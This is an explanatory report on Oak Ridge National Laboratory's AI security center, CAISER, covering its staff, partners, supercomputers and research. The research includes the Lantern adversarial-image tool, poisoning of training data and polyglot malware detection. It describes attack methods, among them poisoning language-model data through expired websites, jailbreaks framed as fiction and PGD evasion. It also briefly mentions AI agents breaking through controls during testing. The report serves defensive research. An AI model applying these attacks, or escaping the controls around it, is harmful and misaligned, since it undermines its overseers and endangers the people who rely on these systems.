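# Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER)

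## What the center is, whom it works for and what it tests

The Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER) is a research center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee. Its staff study how an adversary could attack or misuse AI systems and how to defend them, mostly with national security in mind. ORNL is one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. A contractor, UT-Battelle, manages the lab for the department's Office of Science. The lab runs Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass a quintillion calculations per second.

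ORNL announced the center in late September 2023, and Ballard (2023) reported it on the 27th in *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*. In its launch statement, ORNL described the center as an expansion of its existing Artificial Intelligence for Science and National Security research initiative.

Edmon Begoli, the founding director, traces the idea for the center to a project for the Department of Veterans Affairs that began around 2016. He told reporters at a Defense Writers Group session (2024) that his team was building machine-learning models on veterans' health records, for research on cancer and suicide prevention, when it ran into two questions that nobody could answer. The first was whether the laboratory could give a trained model to outsiders, since someone might use the model to reconstruct the private records behind it. The second was whether it could trust a model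 downloaded from, say, a medical school to help decide which veterans should have surgery, since someone might have tampered with the model's training data. The team did neither.

Begoli was the principal investigator on that project, and he headed ORNL's Advanced Intelligent Systems section when the center opened. Amir Sadovnik, the research lead and one of the center's founders, has a doctorate from Cornell and taught at Lafayette College and the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, before joining the laboratory, according to ORNL's *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*. He still seems to be research lead, because DTIC's *Amir Sadovnik*, an undated profile on a Defense Department site, listed him with that title when it was online in June 2026. The evidence that Begoli is still director is older. R&D World's *AI takes center stage at ORNL, where potential meets risk* (2025) lists him as director, but ORNL's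 2026 web page for the center names no leaders. ORNL advertised for a managing director in January 2026, but that was a business-development job, so the advertisement does not imply that Begoli had left.

### The attacks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This edition concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that act on their own (NIST, 2026). Most of what CAISER studies fits the older categories.

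In data poisoning, an attacker adds malicious examples to a model's training data, and the model learns something its builders never intended. In Begoli's example, someone plants a marker in harmless files that end up in a malware detector's training set. The detector learns to treat the marker as a sign of harmlessness and later lets through malware that carries it. Sadovnik described to the same reporters a paper showing that a person could buy expired websites still used to train language models and fill them with any content. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the data, or even 0.01 percent, was enough to cause trouble.

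An evasion attack alters a model's input, not the model itself, often so slightly that a person would not notice or care. In ORNL's example, a few pieces of black tape on a stop sign can make the sign unrecognizable to a car's autopilot. For language models, the nearest counterpart is the jailbreak, an input meant to make the model do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. For instance, a user might present a forbidden request as a scene in a novel.

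Deepfakes are synthetic text, images, video or sound that pass for real. Unlike attacks on AI systems, they use AI to target people. GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues* describes one that Begoli and a colleague made by merging their faces into a single invented person who spoke in Begoli's voice. A red team is a group of people or programs that plays the adversary to find weaknesses before real attackers do, such as testers who spend a week trying to jailbreak a chatbot before its release.

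Sadovnik explained to the Defense Writers Group why AI needs its own security field, starting with deep neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI. They need so much data that their builders often do not own it, which makes them vulnerable to poisoning. They have billions of parameters, and although engineers can explain each element, they cannot explain how the whole network arrives at a result. A face-recognition network picks its own features, so a change that no human would notice can make it mistake one person for another. The networks can also generate convincing text, images and computer code, including malware. People increasingly let them make decisions, which raises the problem of alignment, or making sure that a system does what its owners want.

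The two men gave that last item different weight. Sadovnik did not want to dismiss the possibility of an AI turning on its makers, but he said it was not the center's main focus or a main threat at the time. Begoli said the center's mission included asking what it would mean for AI to end humanity and quantifying the danger. ORNL's 2026 description of the center does not mention the subject.

### From four tasks to four pillars

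At the launch ORNL gave the center four tasks:

- basic and applied research into the vulnerabilities and national security risks of AI
- ways to test how robust AI tools and products are
- strategic reports and scientific studies, together with industry and national security partners
- education for the public, policymakers and the national security community

It also named four initial domains where the laboratory already had people and programs: cybersecurity, biometrics (recognizing people by their faces or other bodily traits), geospatial intelligence (reading satellite images and similar data) and nuclear nonproliferation. In an ORNL overview of its national security work, Begoli has described the aim in cybersecurity as keeping AI-based defenses from losing to very advanced malware.

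At an early summit, the center's staff presented to 40 researchers and guests. ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems* reports that the morning covered technical work on face recognition, malicious files and influencing language models without access to their inner workings. The afternoon was on philosophy, including how society might adjust as machines come closer to cognition.

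By March 2026, the center's web page, ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, listed four "core research pillars" in place of the four tasks. The first is end-to-end assessment, in which staff examine the model and the hardware, software, data supply, connections to physical equipment and human procedures around it. This wider scope is sensible because an attacker who can get at the training data or the operator doesn't need to defeat the model itself. The second pillar is testing at exascale, which means using Frontier to probe models in very large numbers of parallel runs. The third is vulnerability research, for which the center has built its own tools, including Photon for large-scale testing and Lantern for interactive work.

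TinyML, the fourth pillar, differs from the other three because it involves building AI as well as testing other people's. The term covers machine-learning models small enough to run on a microcontroller, a cheap, low-power chip found in sensors and household appliances. Begoli's team has surveillance drones and long-lived sensor networks in mind, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer Approach to AI*. The work is linked to security because ORNL wants these models to hold up under attack.

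The center's headline list still includes research and testing, as it did in 2023, but no longer includes reports and public education. That work may continue, since Begoli's team stressed outreach to everyone from high school students to senior citizens at the same expo where he presented TinyML. The list of domains now has an entry for autonomous systems such as drones, vehicles and robots. Biometrics no longer has its own entry and appears only in a list of the kinds of system whose weaknesses the center studies. The language has also become more military. ORNL now writes of "real-time battlefield assessments" and of autonomy in contested environments, while the launch statement emphasized risks ranging from individual privacy to international security.

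ORNL calls CAISER "the nation's premier research center" of its kind and says that "no other center can match" the insight its assessments provide. The laboratory does not support these claims with a comparison to any other group.

### Partners and money

The launch statement named two federal partners, the Information Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and the Science and Technology Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security. Colonel Fred Garcia, then director of the AFRL directorate, welcomed a research venture that would ensure someone was guarding "the back door" while the world rushed to adopt AI. Under Secretary Dimitri Kusnezov of Homeland Security expected the center to play a critical role. Neither man described a joint project, funding or a deliverable. ORNL listed both agencies as partners again in a 2026 advertisement for a managing director, but still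 named no project.

In May 2024, ORNL and Vanderbilt University in Nashville announced an agreement to develop methods of AI assurance, which means producing evidence that a system will work as intended. FORNL (2024), a friends' association of the laboratory, republished the announcement. The partners planned to start with the Air Force's autonomous vehicles. Their example was the X-62A VISTA, an experimental jet that had recently flown Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall through simulated combat under AI control. The evidence was meant to help such systems meet the Defense Department's requirements for a "continuous authorization to operate", a standing security approval that depends on constant monitoring rather than a single review. The chief scientist of the Air Force Research Laboratory's (AFRL) Information Directorate endorsed the plan, and another AFRL official joined the panel at the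 announcement, which makes this the most concrete link to the Air Force among the partnership announcements. The partners described only planned work and reported no results.

One aim of the agreement is to give decision-makers the confidence to adopt AI rapidly. When CAISER launched, ORNL promised "objective scientific analysis" of AI's weaknesses. The two goals are compatible as long as testers are free to report that a system is not ready, though sponsors in a hurry will not always welcome that finding.

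ORNL gives no budget or staff numbers for the center in the launch statement, on the 2026 page or in the job advertisement, ORNL's *Managing Director for CAISER* (2026). According to the advertisement, the new manager was to find federal and industrial partners, support proposals and negotiate contracts, and needed a record of securing funding. This suggests that the center must win at least part of its money project by project. The manager also had to be able to obtain a high-level security clearance, and Begoli has said that the center's laboratories share a site with the closely guarded veterans' data, so some of the center's work is likely to stay out of public view.

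None of those three documents mentions a role for CAISER in the Commerce Department's AI testing, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads, or in TRAINS, the interagency taskforce on testing AI for national security risks.

### The leaders' case, and the other evaluators

Begoli justified the center to the Defense Writers Group in April 2024 by saying that it takes on problems that "nobody is truly systematically looking at". This was too strong as a statement about research in general. Other researchers had written the paper on expired websites that Sadovnik described in the same session, and ORNL's launch statement had cited earlier studies of poisoning and of doctored stop signs. Later in the session, Begoli said he was not claiming that the center's staff were the only ones who wanted to work on these weaknesses. He may have meant that no single institution covered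 the whole range, from malware detectors to existential risk, which is harder to refute.

Other federal agencies were also working on AI security. The National Security Agency (NSA) announced an AI Security Center the same month ORNL launched CAISER, and the Commerce Department set up the forerunner of CAISI that November. By 2026 there was plenty of federal work on evaluating AI. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* on a NIST service that grades models on data exclusive to the service. In October, NIST, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break through controls during training or testing without being told to. In November, NIST asked for comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven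 Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The taxonomy draft from the same month has a co-author from the UK's AI Security Institute.

So the claim that the field is empty is no longer true of government, whether or not it was in 2024. But these publications deal more with measurement, shared terms and guidance than with discovering new attacks, so a laboratory with a very large computer still has plenty of work to do.

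Sadovnik was more cautious than his director about how much was known. In 2024 he did not think there was yet a scientific answer to whether large language models posed a real threat, and he saw finding one as one of the first jobs. He also noted that companies' public worry might help make their products look exciting. His doubt is now out of date in at least one respect, since NIST, NSA and CISA treat the advanced cyber capabilities of leading systems as a given and as a reason for new precautions. In spring 2024, according to Inside Defense, the two men named the most pressing risks as the poisoning of language models and the exploitation of weaknesses already present in deployed systems.

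GovCIO Media & Research reported that Begoli wanted more regulation of AI testing and more mature red teaming, but it gave no detail on what the rules should require or who should enforce them. Sadovnik agreed that red teaming was not yet mature. He also considered many of the social questions more important than the technical ones, and wanted the center to bring in people from other fields, including social scientists. For example, a better deepfake detector is of limited use where few people have learned to doubt a video, and both researchers worried about places with low media literacy.

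Neither Sadovnik nor Begoli argues for holding AI back. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security*, Sadovnik encouraged the government to press ahead while measuring the risks it takes, some of which he considers acceptable. He also wants agencies to share what they learn. In ORNL's *Turning AI into something we can trust*, Begoli said that anyone who connects a computer to the internet can expect an attack within minutes, but that AI had not reached that point. He wanted defenses in place before it did.

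### A change of wording

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new terms refer to the same technology. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that several departments, including Energy, were still using both terms.

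Some of CAISER's counterparts have new names as a result. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the NSA's center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. By November ORNL had changed the heading in its website menu to "SI", though headlines below it still used "AI". It is unclear whether CAISER will be renamed. Its page used the name CAISER in March 2026, but that was six months before the order.

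## The Frontier supercomputer and Oak Ridge's wider AI work

ORNL had worked on AI for more than 40 years when it opened CAISER. R&D World traces the work back to the Oak Ridge Applied Artificial Intelligence Project of 1979. The modern phase began with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for computer graphics. They also suit scientific computing and machine learning because they do thousands of simple calculations at once.

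The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, introduced Titan in 2012, Summit in 2018 and Frontier in 2022. According to OLCF, Titan was the first supercomputer to use GPUs on a large scale. Summit ran AI as well as simulations. *Scalable Artificial Intelligence for Science* (Brewer, Kashi et al., 2024), a survey by ORNL staff, cites a group that used Summit and 14 million waveforms to model black hole mergers. By late 2023, ORNL was describing Frontier as a machine built partly for AI.

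### Inside Frontier

Frontier has 9,408 nodes, each roughly a separate computer. A node has one 64-core processor and four AMD MI250X accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Each accelerator contains two dies, and most software treats each die as a separate GPU, which gives eight GPUs per node and 75,264 in the whole machine. "1,000 GPUs on Frontier" could therefore mean 125 nodes if dies are counted, or 250 if accelerators are counted.

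Frontier has a measured speed of 1.353 exaflops, or 1.353 quintillion calculations per second, according to *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026). The figure comes from High-Performance Linpack, a test in which a computer solves a very large system of linear equations. The Top500 list uses this test to rank the world's supercomputers. Frontier ranked third in November 2026, behind LineShine in Shenzhen, which reached 2.198 exaflops, and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, according to *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (蔺, 2026).

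Linpack overstates the practical speed of every large machine. A second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), fetches scattered data and passes results between nodes much more often, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists Frontier at 14.05 petaflops, about 1 percent of its Linpack speed, which was still enough for fourth place in June 2026.

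### Why it suits AI, and what slows it down

Simulating the weather and training a neural network both consist largely of arithmetic on big tables of numbers, which programmers can divide among many GPUs. Brewer and colleagues illustrate the gain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Training it would take 288 years on one Nvidia V100 GPU and seven months on 512 of them. That is close to 288 years divided by 512, so the estimate includes very little loss from dividing the work. Training on 1,024 of the newer A100 GPUs would take 34 days.

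Training can be divided among GPUs in two main ways. In data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data, and the GPUs combine their corrections before the next step. Model parallelism is used when the model is too big for one GPU, so each GPU has only part of it. GPT-3 takes up about 800 gigabytes in training. Each unit that software treats as a GPU on Frontier has 64 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model of that size would need at least 13 of them, which is more than one node has.

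This makes communication a bottleneck. The two halves of an accelerator can exchange up to 200 gigabytes per second in each direction. The limit between accelerators in the same node is 50, and traffic to other nodes has to cross a separate network. It therefore helps to put the parts of a model that exchange the most data closest together. Even then, a GPU that finishes early often sits idle until the others finish.

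Running a trained model puts less load on the network than training one. If the model is small enough, many copies can answer requests independently, with little communication between them. A large language model that spans several GPUs still has to coordinate them for every answer. Much of CAISER's large-scale testing consists of independent runs, so the center can use a lot of Frontier without hitting the network limits that affect a single huge training job.

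Hardware failures are another limit. Graziani and colleagues, who work at ORNL and Argonne National Laboratory, estimated that Frontier has two failures per 100,000 node-hours (a node-hour is one node running for one hour). At that rate, a job using the whole machine could expect a failure about every five hours, and a job using 2,000 nodes about every 25 hours.

The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's state from which it can restart. Checkpoints also take time, because Frontier's nodes all write to one shared storage system. Suppose 2,000 nodes each save 200 gigabytes. At the 6 terabytes per second that most jobs get, this takes a little over a minute. All 2,000 nodes wait during that time, so the checkpoint uses 37 node-hours. A job with twice as many nodes would have twice as much data to write and twice as many nodes waiting, so each checkpoint would use four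 times as many node-hours.

Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely wastes work when a node fails. When checkpoints are cheap relative to the time between failures, the best interval is approximately

√(2 × cost of a checkpoint ÷ failure rate),

with the cost in node-hours and the rate in failures per node-hour. For the 2,000-node job this gives 1,925 node-hours of computing between checkpoints, or about one hour. Saving every 12 minutes, or only every five hours, would cut the job's efficiency by about 5 percent.

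Graziani and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the sizes and lengths of 331,640 jobs that ran on Frontier in 2024. They estimated that 95.7 percent of the machine's computing would go to science if every user saved at the best interval, and 91.4 percent if nobody saved before the end of a job. The true figures are probably lower, because the model leaves out network congestion and programs that hang, which occupy their nodes until someone stops them. AI training can often continue after losing a node and the small batch of data the node was working on, whereas a climate simulation that loses part of its simulated atmosphere has to go back to the last checkpoint.

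Frontier is a shared machine. Researchers apply for node-hours, mostly through two programs, INCITE and ALCC, and run their work as separate jobs that typically last no more than 12 or 24 hours. They also tend to request more time than they use. In the 2024 data, the average job ran for only 46 percent of the average time requested. A security team therefore gets much less computing power than Frontier's headline speed, and the amount depends on the team's allocation.

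### What the laboratory does with AI

Most AI at ORNL is for science, where data are often scarce because they come from expensive experiments or simulations. Scientists also know some things about the answer in advance, such as that energy is conserved. A physics-informed neural network uses this knowledge in training, which penalizes predictions that don't match the data or that violate the relevant equation, so it can learn from fewer examples.

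In one medical project, ORNL researchers trained a language model on 2.7 million cancer pathology reports from six US registries. The model was meant to extract details such as the tumor's location and cell type, which clerks had been coding by hand. Because pathology reports are long, Brewer and colleagues chose a design called BigBird, which compares each word with only some of the others. The project resembles the work on veterans' health records that led to CAISER.

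Other projects speed up simulations with surrogate models, which are neural networks that replace one slow part of a larger program, such as the calculation of turbulence around a helicopter rotor. One study ran thermodynamics surrogates on up to 1,000 GPUs and compared ways of connecting them to the main simulation.

According to AMD, which makes Frontier's chips, researchers have used the supercomputer to cut the analysis of a set of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute, a speedup of more than 10,000 times. A gain of that size depends on the software and the number of processors as well as the quality of the chips.

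The laboratory's AI also helps assess damage to buildings in war zones. ORNL's *AI for national security* says the technology has made a major difference in Ukraine and Gaza, but gives no figures for its accuracy or use. Opponents have a motive to cause errors in these assessments, which could have serious consequences.

ORNL runs much of this work under its AI Initiative, which aims to make AI secure, trustworthy and energy-efficient. CAISER belongs to the security part. ORNL says its researchers also work on "secure-by-design" systems with built-in protection against misuse. A trustworthy model makes decisions that are transparent, reliable and free from bias, even when nobody is attacking it. The work on energy efficiency covers both algorithms and hardware.

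The first two aims overlap. Brewer and colleagues want scientific models to include uncertainty estimates, and they describe a method that uses three neural networks to calculate a range for each prediction. The method can also flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. This helps scientists who are using a model outside its range, and it might catch some crude attacks, but it is less likely to catch altered inputs that look ordinary.

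### The Genesis Mission

Since 2025 much of ORNL's AI work has come under the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program to speed up science with AI. The program aims to double America's scientific productivity, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The department announced the first 278 projects on 22 July 2026, with $293 million in research funding available, MeriTalk reported. Split equally, that would be about $1 million per project. In October the department added 18 awards and put the first-year total at 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Darío Gil, who heads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

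The department chose ORNL to lead nine of the July projects:

- an AI platform for designing fusion power plants
- materials for fusion reactors
- low-energy AI on neuromorphic computers, whose design imitates the brain
- Pipit, a "factory" for AI models that manufacturers can use to develop materials
- the search for rare earth elements
- management of network traffic between AI agents and scientific facilities at different institutions
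- forecasts of surface water and groundwater across the continental United States
- models of the chemistry and biology of soil
- predictions of streamflow and river temperature for power plants in the Tennessee Valley

As ORNL describes them, none of the nine projects is about AI security. The network project comes closest, because agents that work across several institutions give an attacker more ways in, but its stated purpose is to coordinate traffic. The teams must rigorously test whether AI speeds up discovery, but a system could pass that test and still be easy to poison or deceive. ORNL is also a partner in 32 projects that other organizations lead, and some of those may include security work.

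This fits poorly with ORNL's own description of its role, which is to help lead Genesis by advancing "secure, trustworthy, and efficient AI". The neuromorphic project clearly serves efficiency. On security, ORNL has CAISER and its secure-by-design research, but no Genesis project of its own.

### Lux and Discovery

Genesis is also bringing new machines to Oak Ridge. The first, Lux, is now running. It entered the Top500 in November 2026 in 14th place, at 220.79 petaflops. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) describes it as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live. Lux is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026).

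Lux has about a sixth of Frontier's Linpack speed, but Linpack is a poor measure of its capacity for AI work. The test requires 64-bit numbers, which many simulations need, while AI often needs only 8-bit numbers or smaller. Each of Lux's 4,000 or more GPUs is rated about 64 times faster for 8-bit training than for 64-bit simulation. Each also has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a model the size of GPT-3 would fit on three of them, compared with 13 of Frontier's GPUs.

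Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis. The other half are for paying customers, public or private, and for AMD's own development and testing. CAISER would therefore seem to need either a part in a Genesis project or a sponsor willing to pay. Lux has the same level of security controls as Frontier, so it can take export-controlled data. OLCF plans to add the stricter controls required for protected health records and data covered by arms-trafficking rules, both of which matter to CAISER's sponsors.

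Discovery, the second machine, is due in 2028. OLCF (2025) expects it to outperform Frontier significantly in every part of the system. Its intended uses include nuclear energy models, aircraft design and digital twins of patients for precision medicine. ORNL also promises more bandwidth throughout, which should ease the communication bottleneck. But Graziani and colleagues expect the machines after today's exascale generation to fail more often per node-hour, because their nodes and software will be more complex. They recommend putting storage in each node so that large jobs no longer have to queue for shared storage.

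## Testing one system at a time: images, faces and files

The center's tool Lantern works at a much smaller scale than Frontier. One person uses it to attack one model with one image, adjusting the attack until it works. *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and demonstrates it on two models. Begoli and Sadovnik are among the authors, and ORNL's internal research fund paid for the work.

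### How Lantern works

A session has five steps:

1. The user chooses a model and uploads an image.
2. The user chooses an attack and sets its parameters, such as how far each pixel may change.
3. The user draws a mask over the part of the image that the attack may alter.
4. Lantern runs the attack and displays the original image, the altered image and the difference between them.
5. If the attack failed, or the change is too easy to see, the user adjusts the settings and runs it again.

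Lantern's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library that the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, partly funded. ART contains more than 30 evasion attacks and works with models from all the major machine-learning frameworks. Lantern adds a web interface, the mask and the side-by-side images. It also inspects each attack's code to identify its settings and creates input boxes for them. New attacks appear almost daily, according to Young and colleagues, and a developer can add one to Lantern with a few lines of code if it already follows ART's format.

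They built Lantern mainly for machine-learning scientists and security researchers, but also to show nonexperts how a human attacker would work. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* reports that Begoli presented it in June 2025 as a way to understand threats to infrastructure and to shorten security evaluations, which can take people months.

### Projected gradient descent

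When engineers train a neural network, a program measures the model's error, called the loss, and changes the model's parameters in the direction that makes the loss smaller. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues described in 2018, turns the same method against a finished model. It leaves the parameters alone and changes the image in the direction that makes the loss larger. With a mask, each step is

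xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · m · sign(gₜ), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

where:

- x₀ is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and xₜ is the image after t steps
- gₜ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value rises
- sign(gₜ) keeps only the direction, so it is +1 where raising the pixel increases the loss and −1 where lowering it does
- α is the size of each step
- m is the mask, which is 1 where the attack may change the image and 0 everywhere else
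- ε is the most that any pixel may differ from its original value
- clip moves any value that has passed this limit back to the limit (the "projection" in the name)

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The step size is 0.03, the limit is 0.10, and raising the pixel's value increases the loss at every step. The first three steps take the pixel to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59. The fourth would take it to 0.62, so clipping sets it to 0.60, and it stays there. A pixel outside the mask stays at 0.50.

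To get a specific wrong answer, the attacker measures the loss against that answer and subtracts each step instead of adding it. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step as large as the limit allows, so the pixel above would go from 0.50 to 0.60. PGD is usually more effective because it recalculates the gradient after every small step. Both attacks need the gradient, so the attacker must have the model or a good imitation of it.

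### The minivan and the face

In the first demonstration, the user tries to make ResNet50, a standard image classifier, mistake a minivan for a sports car. The mask confines the changes to the minivan's bumper. Young and colleagues write that the attack succeeded because the model "is classifying the altered image as a minivan". But the image does show a minivan, so that result would be a failure. They probably meant to write "sports car", though the text gives no scores for either class to confirm this.

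The mask makes the test more realistic, since an attacker could put a sticker on a bumper but could not repaint a whole street. But the demonstration alters only a digital image, and a real sticker would have to work from different angles and in different light. The center's staff have also tried physical attacks. Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that Sadovnik has T-shirts with a logo that can confuse face recognition, and Sadovnik said patches could make a tank look like a school bus to a vision system. Neither said how often these attacks work.

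The second demonstration uses ArcFace, a face-recognition model that converts each photo into a list of numbers and matches two photos to the same person if their lists are close enough. Young and colleagues imagine someone who wants a photo that still looks like them but no longer matches their picture in a database. The attack has to increase the distance between the two photos' lists.

The researchers ran ART's standard PGD attack with several values of ε. When ε was above 0.1, the altered photos were noisy enough to look suspicious. They then tuned other settings, for example by replacing L2 distance (the straight-line distance) with L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences). They say that tuning can turn an obvious, ineffective attack into a subtle, highly effective one. They support this with example images but give no match scores in the text.

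### One tailored attack or thousands of standard ones

Researchers usually judge an attack by its success rate over a large set of images. Young and colleagues accept that academic journals and conferences need this for statistical significance, but they think it misrepresents a real adversary. Someone who wants to get past a face scanner has one face to disguise, so they will try different attacks and settings on a photo of it and will not care whether the combination that works would also work on anyone else's.

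Suppose a tester tries two settings on ten images. The first works on images 1 to 6 and the second on images 5 to 9. The tester would report success rates of 60 and 50 percent, but an attacker choosing the better setting for each image would succeed on nine of the ten. Choosing a setting for each image always works at least as well as using the best single setting for all of them, so a standard test can make a model look safer than it is.

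However, this objection applies only to using the same settings for every image. A program could still test many images by trying many settings on each and counting the images on which at least one worked, which would give a success rate for a tailored attack. Judging whether a change is noticeable is harder to automate, because the same ε can be obvious on a clear sky and invisible on gravel.

A hand-tuned attack proves that a model can fail, which may be all an agency needs to know before it installs a face scanner, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. It is also a poor way to compare defenses, because the result depends on the tester's skill and patience. If an attack beats one defense after five minutes and has not beaten another after ten, the second may be stronger, or the tester may have had better luck with the first. Young and colleagues partly acknowledge these limits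 by suggesting the addition of Armory, an existing evaluation tool, to give users more quantitative results. They also did not test whether people find better attacks with Lantern than without it.

Begoli and Sadovnik also used averages to compare techniques. In *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik studied the effects of shrinking a model to fit on a microcontroller. Engineers can store the model's numbers less precisely (quantization), remove some of its connections (pruning) or make groups of connections share a value (clustering). The researchers altered both the training data and the test data with the FGSM and PGD attacks, then measured the shrunken models' accuracy.

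Shrinking generally made the models less robust. Combining several techniques did no more harm than using one alone, which is useful to engineers, who often need more than one to make a model fit. Some techniques may even help against very small changes to the input. ORNL is more optimistic on the center's web page, where it advertises TinyML models that "remain robust under adversarial pressure". Both can be true if the center has found ways to make up for the lost robustness.

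### The cost of a deepfake

Begoli's estimate of what deepfakes cost is also based on a single case, the video that merged his face with a colleague's. The colleague made it from one of Begoli's talks on YouTube. Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that making it took two and a half hours and $20, and that he suspected detecting such a fake would take months and about $100,000. GovCIO Media & Research gave the figures from the same session as roughly two hours and $10 to make the video, and months and more than $100,000 to debunk it.

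By these figures, detecting a fake costs 5,000 or 10,000 times as much as making one. The production cost comes from work the center did, but the detection cost is a guess, and Begoli gave no method for it. He mentioned detectors that look for blood flow under the skin, which he said need sophisticated equipment.

The comparison probably exaggerates the defender's disadvantage. Most of a detector's cost is in building it, and its owner can then use it on many videos, so the cost per video could be far below $100,000. Debunking a video also doesn't always require a detector. Anyone who found the original talk on YouTube could have shown that this one was fake. Begoli's basic point, that making a convincing fake is cheap and proving it fake can be slow, doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

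At the same session, Sadovnik asked how much worse AI-generated propaganda is than the output of 100 hired writers, which can't be determined from production costs alone.

### Files with two identities

A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats. The same file might open as a picture in one program and run as a script in another. Such files can evade malware detectors, because many detectors first identify a file's format and then run only the checks for that format. A detector that identifies the file as a picture may never check it for a script. In a 2020 test by Bridges and colleagues, four commercial products missed all 199 malicious files that combined a JPEG image with a Java program.

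In *Where the Polyglots Are* (2024), Koch, Dixon and colleagues investigated whether criminals and spies used polyglot files. They searched public threat reports between November 2022 and January 2023, and obtained the files themselves from online malware databases. They found 15 attack chains that used a polyglot and 30 distinct samples, 16 of which combine an image with another format. The users included the North Korean group Lazarus and the distributors of IcedID, a program that steals banking details.

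The team then built a detector, PolyConv, by adapting an existing neural network for finding malware. PolyConv reads a file's raw bytes, so it works without first identifying the format. It examines 16 bytes at a time instead of the original network's 512, which helps it detect a very short script inside a large file.

The team needed far more than 30 files to train and test PolyConv, so they collected harmless files in 13 formats from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and wrote a program to join them in the ways the team had seen attackers use. The test set had 213,109 polyglots and 9,975 ordinary files. The team kept the files they used to make polyglots separate from the ordinary files, so that PolyConv could not succeed just by recognizing a file it had seen before.

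PolyConv achieved an F1 score of 99.20 percent at telling polyglots from ordinary files. The best existing tool scored 93.32 percent. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are polyglots, and recall is the share of polyglots that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 96 percent of the test files were polyglots, which makes the 99.20 percent less impressive. A program that called every file a polyglot would have perfect recall and 95.5 percent precision, for an F1 score of 97.7 percent. It would beat all the existing tools without being able to tell polyglots from other files.

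It is also hard to tell from the score how often PolyConv raises false alarms. If all its errors were false alarms, it wrongly flagged about a third of the ordinary files, but if they were all missed polyglots, it missed about 1.6 percent of the polyglots and raised no false alarms. The false-alarm rate was probably much closer to zero than to a third, since PolyConv scored 0.99998 out of 1 for the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible alarm threshold. But false alarms matter more in practice than in this test, because most real files are ordinary. If a website received a million uploads, of which 100 were polyglots, a false-alarm rate of just 1 percent would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

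A second version of PolyConv, which names every format in a file, scored 99.47 percent, against 83.74 percent for the best existing tool. This is better evidence because a program can't get a high score on this task by giving the same answer every time.

The test used only harmless files, so it included none of the 30 real samples. The same program made the polyglots for training and testing, so the detector might miss files joined in a new way. Koch and colleagues do not guarantee that it works on formats outside the training data, and they say Microsoft Office files, a common carrier of malware, still need study. An attacker could also hide the second file in a very large one, past the point where PolyConv stops reading.

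The team scanned the GitHub files for malware and removed anything suspicious. That would not stop the poisoning in Begoli's malware example, because the marked files are harmless and would pass the scan. Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that poisoning is very hard to find in a finished model and can survive several rounds of retraining by later users. He wanted someone to certify training data in advance, as inspectors do with food. Sadovnik mentioned the less drastic method of giving data from doubtful sources less weight in training.

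Stripping unneeded data from images is a simpler defense than detecting polyglots. The team's ImSan tool copies only the data needed to display an image and discards the rest. The researchers checked its results by hand on a random sample of 392 image polyglots. It worked on all of them, so the true failure rate for files like these is probably below 0.8 percent. ImSan also avoids false alarms because it doesn't have to decide whether a file is a polyglot.

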